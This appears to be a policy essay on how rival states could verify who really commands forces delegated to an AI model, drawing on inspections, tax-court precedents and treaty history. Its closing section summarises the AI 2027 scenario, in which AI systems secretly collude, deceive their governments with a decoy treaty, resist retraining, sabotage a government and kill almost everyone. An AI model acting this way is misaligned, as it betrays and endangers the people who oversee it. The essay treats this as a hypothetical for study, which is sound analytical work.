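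Interviews can expose a facade even when nobody involved wants to report it. If inspectors separately ask ten members of a crew what happened between the alarm and the launch, a false story has to be consistent across all ten accounts. Chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed subject to protect other secrets. Scher suggests that the home country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. This oversight would make the interview more acceptable to A but less useful, since few officers will contradict their government while its representative is listening.

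Researchers disagree about whether to develop better lie detectors. Scher would fund the research and use even weak signals as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the detectors. Current tests also produce too many false alarms for this kind of search. Suppose 12 of 500 officers know about the hidden channel and lie about it, and a test flags 80% of liars and 10% of truthful people. It would flag about 10 of the 12 and 49 of the others, so only about one in six flagged officers would be lying.

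National intelligence agencies can work without A's permission, and an intercepted telephone call during a crisis might show where A's decisions are really made. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will flood intelligence services with disinformation and noise and may weaken the security of electronic communications, which would make human sources more important. If so, B's best evidence may come from one person in A whom it can't name. B could act on that person's report, but it would have trouble convincing anyone else.

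### Equipment with no declared purpose

Inspectors could also look for staff and communications that the declared system does not need. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear plants, partly by visiting them during construction, to make sure they contain no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres. In A's command centre, inspectors could trace the cables and ask why a copy of the radar feed goes to another building, or why a general is on duty every night at a site where the model is said to make the decisions.

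Most of these oddities will have innocent explanations. The second building may handle civilian air traffic, and the general may be there to deal with accidents. B would learn more from things that have only one plausible use. If A's crews obey only the model's signed digital orders, they don't need codes that authenticate a spoken launch order. A safe full of current codes would be strong evidence of a human channel, unless A had declared one as a backup to the model.

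A could make such finds easier to interpret by listing in advance everyone the system needs and every connection it uses. Inspectors could then ask A to explain anything not on the list. But the list would not cover an ordinary phone call to a crew that recognises the general's voice.

### How tax courts find the real decision-maker

British courts have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century. For tax purposes, a company can be resident in Britain if the people who really run it do so from Britain, even if its registered office is elsewhere. Some companies have an official board abroad and influential owners or advisers in Britain, so judges have to work out who makes the decisions.

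In De Beers v Howe (1906), the company was registered in South Africa, mined its diamonds there and held its shareholders' meetings there. But most of its directors lived in England, and the board settled almost all the important business except the mining at its meetings in London. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a company resides where its "central management and control actually abides", so De Beers resided in Britain. The judges considered how the company conducted its business rather than just where it was registered, much as B would have to look beyond A's declaration.

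Unit Construction v Bullock (1960) involved something closer to a facade. Three companies in East Africa had their own boards, and their rules required those boards to meet outside Britain. In practice the boards left the decisions to the parent company's directors in London. The House of Lords found that the companies were resident in Britain, even though the companies' rules gave those directors no right to run them. The evidence was unusually good because the group wanted to prove that the companies were run from London, which would lower its tax bill, whereas A would want to hide such evidence from B.

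Wood v Holden (2006) shows that signing papers someone else prepared can be a real decision. A Dutch trust company was the sole director of a firm that was part of a British couple's tax plan, and it signed papers that the couple's accountants had prepared. The tax commissioners who first heard the case thought that merely signing was not enough to run a company. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises and influences from one who dictates, and found that the director had made the decision itself.

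B could likewise ask whether the verified model would have refused a bad proposal. The judges had to infer what a director would have done, but inspectors could give the model a bad proposal and observe its response. The legal test is too lenient for B, though. In law, a director who accepts every sensible plan from an adviser still runs the company, but B would worry about a general staff that chose which plans the model saw.

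Unlike B, the courts could also order people to produce documents and answer lawyers' questions under oath, with penalties for lying. They usually ruled on events from several years earlier, and a late judgment could still recover the tax. B might be able to answer its question just as well from letters, drafts and minutes from A's headquarters, if A kept them and B could see them before the next crisis.

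### How long A takes to act

B may be able to use its own sensors to measure how long A takes to respond to a warning. A response within four seconds, for example, would be too fast for a committee to have met after the warning.

| Time from warning to act | Who could have made the decision |
|---|---|
| A few seconds | The verified model, another AI, or whoever wrote a rule in advance |
| Two minutes | Also an officer on duty |
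| An hour | Also a leader whom the staff can reach by telephone |
| A week | Anyone, including a committee with its own advisers |

Fast responses rule out people who deliberate after the warning, but not people who decided beforehand. A general could have ordered last year that crews fire on any aircraft that crosses a certain line. Speed also isn't evidence against a hidden second AI, which could respond as quickly as the verified one.

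Differences in delay may be more informative. Suppose A's launchers usually fire four seconds after the model's order, but changes of alert level take nine minutes. The longer delay may come from a safety check that A declared, or from a general reading the model's recommendation. A and B could agree on a maximum delay for each kind of act, and A would have to explain any longer one.

Such limits work for air defence but are much less suitable for the most important decisions. In a week-long crisis, A has time to hold many meetings before each move, and B should want it to use that time. If A had to act within seconds to prove that no human had interfered, it could not wait for a false alarm to clear. It would also struggle to keep a promise that humans control its major military decisions.

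### Whether A behaves like its model

Inspectors can compare what the inspected party does with what the verified model would have chosen. Suppose they do this for 20 incidents. If the model is making the decisions, they expect a match in only 90% of the incidents, because they have to guess some of the information the model received. If someone else is making the decisions, they expect a match in 60%.

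A match is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the model decides. A mismatch is 0.4/0.1 = 4 times as likely if someone else does. If 18 of the 20 incidents match, the evidence favours the model by

(0.9/0.6)^18 × (0.1/0.4)^2 ≈ 92 to 1.

If B had thought a facade was ten times as likely as an honest deployment, it should now think an honest deployment is about nine times as likely as a facade.

| Matches in 20 incidents | What the evidence favours |
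|---|---|
| 20 | The model, by about 3,300 to 1 |
| 18 | The model, by about 92 to 1 |
| 16 | The model, by about 2.6 to 1 |
| 15 | Someone else, by about 2.3 to 1 |
| 14 | Someone else, by about 14 to 1 |

The result depends heavily on the 60%, which B can't measure because it doesn't know who the other decider might be. A's generals may have trained the model to follow their own doctrine. If their choices match B's calculation 85% of the time, 18 matches favour the model by only about 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

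If a facade copies the model until a crisis comes, the ordinary record is useless as evidence. Both explanations then predict a match 90% of the time, so B learns no more from 2,000 routine incidents than from 20. Only crises provide evidence, and three that all match would favour the model by 1.5^3, or about 3.4 to 1. B would have that evidence only after going through all three.

B could sharpen the test by guessing less about the inputs. The two sides could rerun the model on A's sealed inputs in a neutral room. B would bring its own record of what A's forces did, and only the word "match" or "mismatch" would leave the room. If the genuine model then matched 99% of the time, one mismatch would favour another decider by 40 to 1. Unlike replaying a log entry, this test compares the model's answer with an act that B saw for itself.

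In a joint exercise, both sides would know the inputs from the start. B could fly unarmed drones along an agreed route and compare A's response with the model's. The exercise would be most useful in scenarios where the model's decision should differ from what A's generals want, as Dahl's test for a ruling group requires. But A would know it was in an exercise and would lose nothing by obeying the model.

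A neutral body could make the exercises harder to recognise by scattering them among ordinary incidents. A might know that 20 of the next 400 unidentified aircraft would be tests, but not which ones. That would bring the tests closer to normal conditions, but it would be very risky, because A's crews might shoot at an airliner they took for a drone or ignore a real attack they took for a test. A and B could reasonably limit surprise tests to situations where a mistake would not start a war, but then they would learn nothing about how A makes decisions when a mistake could start one.

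### Adding weak checks together

None of these checks is strong alone, but a cheater has to get past all of them. The online essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell to distinguish attackers who don't mind being noticed, and can try as often as they like, from states that want to stay in an agreement while breaking it. Such a state has to remain hidden every time, and it has reason not to cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, is greater than what it expects to gain.

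Suppose B uses four independent checks, each with a 20% chance of finding a hidden decision-maker in time. Together they have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8^4), which is above the 50% that would deter A in the first example of the bargain.

The total chance of detection is misleading if the checks share a blind spot. If two of the four look for computers, they cannot find a group of officers, and the total falls to 36%. If A also picks officers who are loyal enough to stay silent and skilled enough to lie, the other two checks may both fail for the same reason. B should therefore work out the total separately for a second AI and for a human channel, and judge the agreement by the lower one.

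### What A would have to reveal

Almost every useful check would also help B plan an attack on A.

| Check | What B wants to know | What else B would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing cables | Whether another centre can command the launchers | Which cables to cut |
| Interviewing crews | Whose orders they obey | Their training, routines and morale |
| Timing responses | Whether people had time to intervene | How long A needs to react to an attack |
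| Running sealed inputs | Whether A acted as the model would | Possibly, which aircraft A's radars missed |
| Joint exercises | Whether launchers follow the model | How A responds to a particular approach |

Under the conduct test, if B can run the model and correctly predict A's choices 99% of the time, B has excellent evidence that the model decides. But B can also run it to look for an attack that the model would fail to recognise. A might therefore want a human who can overrule the model just to be less predictable, even if A has no plan to cheat.

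Daley describes a cycle that can make this problem worse in an agreement about AI training. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions leave the other side uncertain, and the agreement's opponents on that side use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which increases the original fear. Better analysis by AI does not necessarily help, since a system that detects more violations can also extract more secrets from the same data. Inspectors may also store data that looks harmless today and learn more from it with a later system.

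Daley calls his main remedy filterability. The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, so that it doesn't have to trust them to ignore everything else. The neutral room that releases one word is a simple example. He says nobody yet knows whether this can work against a determined state across a whole agreement. It would be especially hard for interviews, because an inspector can't be made to forget what a crew member accidentally reveals.

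Some uncertainty will remain, and technical experts can't decide how much is acceptable. Daley's example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than results from seismology. The treaty agreed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required close inspection.

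Opponents of that ban pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how practical it was depended on disputed assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a bargain between A and B would have an easier argument, because a general could give the real orders by telephone, without any special geology or construction. B's government would have to explain why it was accepting an easily understood risk that inspectors couldn't rule out.

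### Inspections that nobody has to request

If B becomes suspicious, it needs a way to inspect quickly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice, and the inspected state may not refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. A demand is a public accusation that can damage relations even if the inspectors find nothing, and it may reveal what the accuser's spies know.

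The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would spare B that accusation. Their proposal, from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Only two-party treaties banned interfering with the other side's satellites and similar sensors, or deliberately hiding things from them. International inspectorates, which were much more common in treaties with many members, used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. The centre's design for a global AI treaty combines constant remote monitoring with visits when something looks wrong.

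A and B could adapt the idea by choosing triggers that concern decisions as well as chips. An inspection might follow any launch without a matching log entry, any delay beyond the agreed limit, or a poor result in the conduct test. Suppose a poor result means that 14 or fewer incidents in a batch of 20 match. With the figures used earlier, an honest A would trigger an inspection in about 1% of batches, while a decider who matched the model 60% of the time would trigger one in about 87%. At one batch a month, an honest A would face an unnecessary inspection about once in seven years.

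To find a human channel, inspectors would have to interview the crew quickly, before they forget a telephone call or agree on a story. Inspectors who already lived near the launch sites could begin interviews the same day. The United States has kept resident safety inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, according to Scher, but those inspectors work for the country's own government.

If the hidden decision-maker copied the verified model's decisions until a crisis, none of these triggers would trip beforehand. When one did, B's inspectors would be asking to enter A's command network while A feared an attack from B. The agreement could define refusal as a violation, an option that Baker and colleagues mention. But an honest A would also want to keep inspectors out at that moment, so B would learn very little from a refusal about who was making A's decisions.

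## What can rivals agree on if they cannot confirm who decides?

Even after a careful search, B cannot be sure who makes A's decisions. B can still sign an agreement if a facade would harm A more than it helped, or if the agreement would protect B no matter who gives A's orders.

### What a facade costs the cheater

A would have to pay to keep a second AI ready, but a general staff costs almost nothing extra because A already pays for its offices, radios and crews.

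Obeying the verified model may be a greater burden on A than the equipment for the facade. To keep B's confidence, A has to follow the model in every matter B can observe, even when A's generals would prefer something else. If the model lowers the alert level, A's forces have to stand down. B therefore gets much of what it negotiated for until A uses the hidden channel.

A's leader also has to trust everyone who knows about that channel. An officer might defect to B, or a small group that can command forces outside the official system might use them against the leader.

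If B discovers the facade, A loses the agreement. Suppose A receives the payoffs from the earlier example every year, 3 with the agreement and 1 without it. A surprise attack worth 5 brings A 2 more than an honest year would, and losing one later year of the agreement cancels that gain. If the attack is worth 20, A gains 17 and would have to lose eight and a half years of the agreement to cancel it. The threat of losing the agreement would do little to deter A if the attack destroys B's forces.

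A also has to choose when to use a channel that may work only once. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied this choice for double agents, cracked codes and other resources that a state risks losing by using them. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret flaws in a rival's computers. They calculate the value of such a resource as

*V* = *pG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *pw*(*P* − *S*)].

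Here *p* is the chance that a year's stakes are high enough for the owner to act, and *G* is the average gain when the owner acts. *P* is the chance that the resource survives a year unused, *S* is the chance that it survives use, and *w* discounts later gains. The owner sets the minimum stakes for acting at the level that maximizes *V*.

To apply this to a facade, suppose each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, a pattern Axelrod and Iliev use for rare, very important events. Let *w* be 0.9, and assume that overruling the model always exposes the channel, so *S* is 0.

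| Chance that an unused channel survives the year | Lowest stakes at which A should use it |
|---|---|
| 99% | 32 |
| 90% | 16 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 10% | 1 |

A few loyal officers can keep a secret for years, so A would do best to save a human channel for the greatest crisis. Better inspections make the channel less likely to stay secret, which gives A reason to use it sooner, in a smaller crisis. That limits what A can win by surprise, but inspectors who are close to finding the channel could prompt A to use it.

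In the model, events set the stakes, but A could start a crisis itself. Axelrod also warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. B would be prone to this error after ten quiet years in which A's forces had followed the verified AI.

### A second channel with an innocent purpose

An honest A would also want a backup in case the verified model fails. B may find a telephone line to the launchers and an officer on duty beside it, but A would probably have both whether or not it was honest.

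An agreement that allows only declared backups makes an undeclared second channel much stronger evidence of a facade. Suppose every cheating state would have a second channel, and 90% of honest states would keep one as a backup if there were no rule. A cheating state would then be only 1.1 times as likely as an honest one to have a second channel. But if just 5% of honest states would break the rule, a cheating state would be 20 times as likely as an honest one to have an undeclared channel.

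In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) used similar reasoning to argue that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. If nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine was for. If only the authority could mine it, any national mine would be a warning sign, or "red light", whatever its owner said it was for.

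A and B cannot ban general staffs, but they could ban undeclared links to launchers. If A wanted a human backup as well as spare copies of the model, it could keep the launch codes in a sealed container that alerts B when anyone opens it. The agreement could let staff officers shoot down incoming aircraft but not order an attack. Only a lock on the other weapons would enforce that limit.

This arrangement has serious drawbacks. B would know which sites to destroy to leave A without any command. An honest A might also have to break the seal during a crisis, when the alert would frighten B most. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called for danger signals that come early enough for other nations to respond, but an open container might give B only a few minutes.

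### Limits that hold whoever decides

Agreements differ in how much they depend on knowing who decides.

| Agreement | What B has to verify | How a hidden decision-maker could still harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on weapons or chips | Numbers and locations | Using the forces that the limits allow |
| Pooled project | What happens to the shared resources | Using resources that A kept outside |
| Jointly watched data centre | Which models run there | Giving orders from somewhere else |
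| Transfer in stages | That each step is real | Waiting for a late step |
| Transfer of all authority at once | That A's forces obey only the shared system | Commanding forces that A only pretended to transfer |

Schelling (1980) observes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that when one side cannot see whether the other keeps a promise, the two may have to bargain over something visible instead. Nobody can check how each person voted in a secret ballot, but someone buying votes can pay if their preferred candidate wins. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless.

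A and B could likewise limit launchers, move bombers back from the border and store warheads away from their missiles. If loading the missiles takes a day and B can watch the storage site, B gets a day's warning whether the order comes from the verified model, another AI or a general. The agreement could also count any shot fired across the border from A's side as A's violation, so A could not excuse it by blaming the model.

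Limits on AI development can work similarly. Harack and colleagues imagine rivals who believe that developing AI shifts power between them more than running it does. These rivals could confine major development to large data centres in known places and run their military AI in protected containers, which Harack and colleagues call highly speculative. A state that began to leave the agreement would expose its development to attack but keep much of its military AI, so its rival would have less to gain from striking first.

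The main objection to such limits is that they do not give B the cautious decision-maker it hoped to face when it verified the model. A reckless general with fifty missiles could still start a war, and limits on chips would not restrain the general. Storing warheads separately from missiles also creates a target, so a state that feared losing its store might rush to load the warheads in a crisis.

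### Pooled projects and jointly watched data centres

In a pooled project, states put money, chips or staff into a joint institution. Harack and colleagues rated such agreements as already verifiable in 2025. They reason that states often create institutions to solve shared problems, and that these institutions usually give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. Most such institutions have dealt with fairly minor matters, but the European Coal and Steel Community pooled industries that were central to its members' security and prosperity.

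The rating covers only what states put into the project. If A contributes 10,000 chips, B can track them through the project's accounts and B's own staff there, but it learns little about who commands A's launchers. Some proposals go further and allow dangerous AI development only inside one joint project. Members would then also have to verify that nobody was doing such work elsewhere, which would again require searching for hidden computers.

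Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a pooled project in detail. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The proposal, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, gives the United States 52% of the votes and puts half of the data centres there. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, to stop the United States from seizing them once AGI exists. The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model, which no one could use unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

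As with multi-party licences, these safeguards let members obstruct a project as well as protect it. A member could shut down the data centres during an unrelated quarrel. Forethought also worries that bureaucracy could make the project fall behind its competitors or handle AI incompetently, and that more participants would make secrets harder to keep. The founders would all be American allies, and China could join later but without a founder's powers. If two rivals had equal votes, neither could outvote the other to settle a dispute.

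A jointly watched data centre requires less cooperation. In the version Harack and colleagues describe, a neutral state or international body controls the building, while both rivals inspect and monitor it. Nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the site. If the rivals also ran their own AI there, either would lose its chips by leaving the agreement. They could gradually increase this potential loss by moving more chips there at the same pace.

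A and B could run their verified models side by side in such a building, and each would have good evidence of which model the other was running. But A's air defence would depend on a long communications link that an enemy could cut, so the arrangement suits decisions that can wait an hour, such as routine changes of alert level, better than decisions to fire. The host country could also seize the building, and Harack and colleagues say that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

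Harack and colleagues also ask how much a state should worry if perfect checks cover only 80% of its rival's computing hardware. They answer that it depends on the agreement's purpose. If the purpose is to slow the training of very large models, leaving 20% unchecked may be tolerable. If it is to know who can order an attack, even 1% unchecked is too much, since it could include the one server that a hidden AI needs.

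### Transfers in small steps

Schelling suggests dividing a risky exchange into parts. Suppose two people each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever pays first risks the other not paying. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to continue. Axelrod adds that a treaty can sometimes keep the stakes of its stages roughly equal, so that they are never high enough at any one stage to justify a surprise.

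Weapons are harder to divide in this way because every launcher B gives up makes B weaker in the next round, whereas a gift to the Red Cross does not help the person who stops paying. Suppose A and B each have 100 launchers and transfer ten at a time to a joint system that holds them back. If A's transfers are fake, A has 100 usable launchers against B's 90 after one step, and 100 against 10 after nine. A patient cheat would comply fully in the early steps.

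B could make the later steps smaller by transferring a tenth of its remaining launchers each time. A cheating A's advantage would then grow by 11% at every step. B would need 22 steps to get down to about ten launchers, which would give inspectors more time but also both governments more chances to change their minds.

States can reveal information in stages too. Harack and colleagues describe an escrow in which a state seals a file with a cryptographic commitment and opens parts of it later. A could seal a list of everyone able to command its launchers, then let B choose entries to open. A might wait a year to open them at first, and later only a day. A false list could go unnoticed for years unless the openings are unpredictable, and the list could still be incomplete even if they are.

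The order of the steps can also decide whether states accept a plan at all, as shown by the 1946 proposal for international nuclear control, which never took effect. According to the IAEA, the United States would have handed over its know-how first, then its plants and nuclear material, and its weapons last. But a worldwide uranium survey would have brought foreign staff into the Soviet Union early on. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, the facilities on their soil would leave them in a favourable position. That advantage gave Moscow a reason to be suspicious. In the UN debate, the Soviet delegate also objected that the United States would dominate the new agency through its voting majority.

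### The treaty AI in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a treaty in which the United States and China hand authority to a shared AI called Consensus-1. Both of the scenario's endings include this treaty.

In the ending where AI development slows for a time, the two countries' AI systems design an AI called Consensus-1, which must put enforcing the treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1 and that show whether anyone has tampered with them. Factories switch to making these chips, and both countries replace their old ones at the same pace so that neither can gain by backing out. International monitors check the replacement.

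The designers do not try to find every old chip. Once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government wanting to attack the other country would first have to defeat much of its own military and industry. In an example from *AI 2027*, a state that backs out when the replacement is 30% complete would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's. Later, a state's own treaty-bound systems would search for its hidden data centres.

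This is a different answer to the problem of a hidden decision-maker, because B would not have to find A's general staff if most of A's forces refused the staff's orders. But it works only if Consensus-1 controls most of the country's forces. In a country like A, where human crews operate the launchers, replacing 30% of the chips might not take any launchers out of the generals' control.

In both endings, the monitored replacement goes ahead and the treaty is still a deception. In the ending where the race continues, both countries' AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. They design Consensus-1 as a compromise between themselves, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is loyal, but the Chinese one secretly offers to betray its government. The two AIs agree on a public treaty as a decoy, and Consensus-1 also enforces their private bargain.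 The White House knows about this, but Beijing doesn't. When protests break out in China in 2030, its AI systems sabotage the government's response, and a coup follows.

The monitors were checking the right chips, but they could not tell whose purposes the new system served. A and B would face the same danger if they let their own AI systems design a shared machine that neither government understood. The scenario is weak evidence about how likely this is. It compares guessing about such capable systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and it recommends neither ending.

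Even a well-designed treaty AI would require both states to accept serious risks. Consensus-1 is a credible commitment because no government can overrule it, but this also means no government can correct it. If A and B relied on one shared system, a single fault could leave both defenceless against a third country. A prudent government might therefore keep a few submarines outside the system in case it failed, and its rival would have no way to tell whether they were a backup or preparation for an attack.
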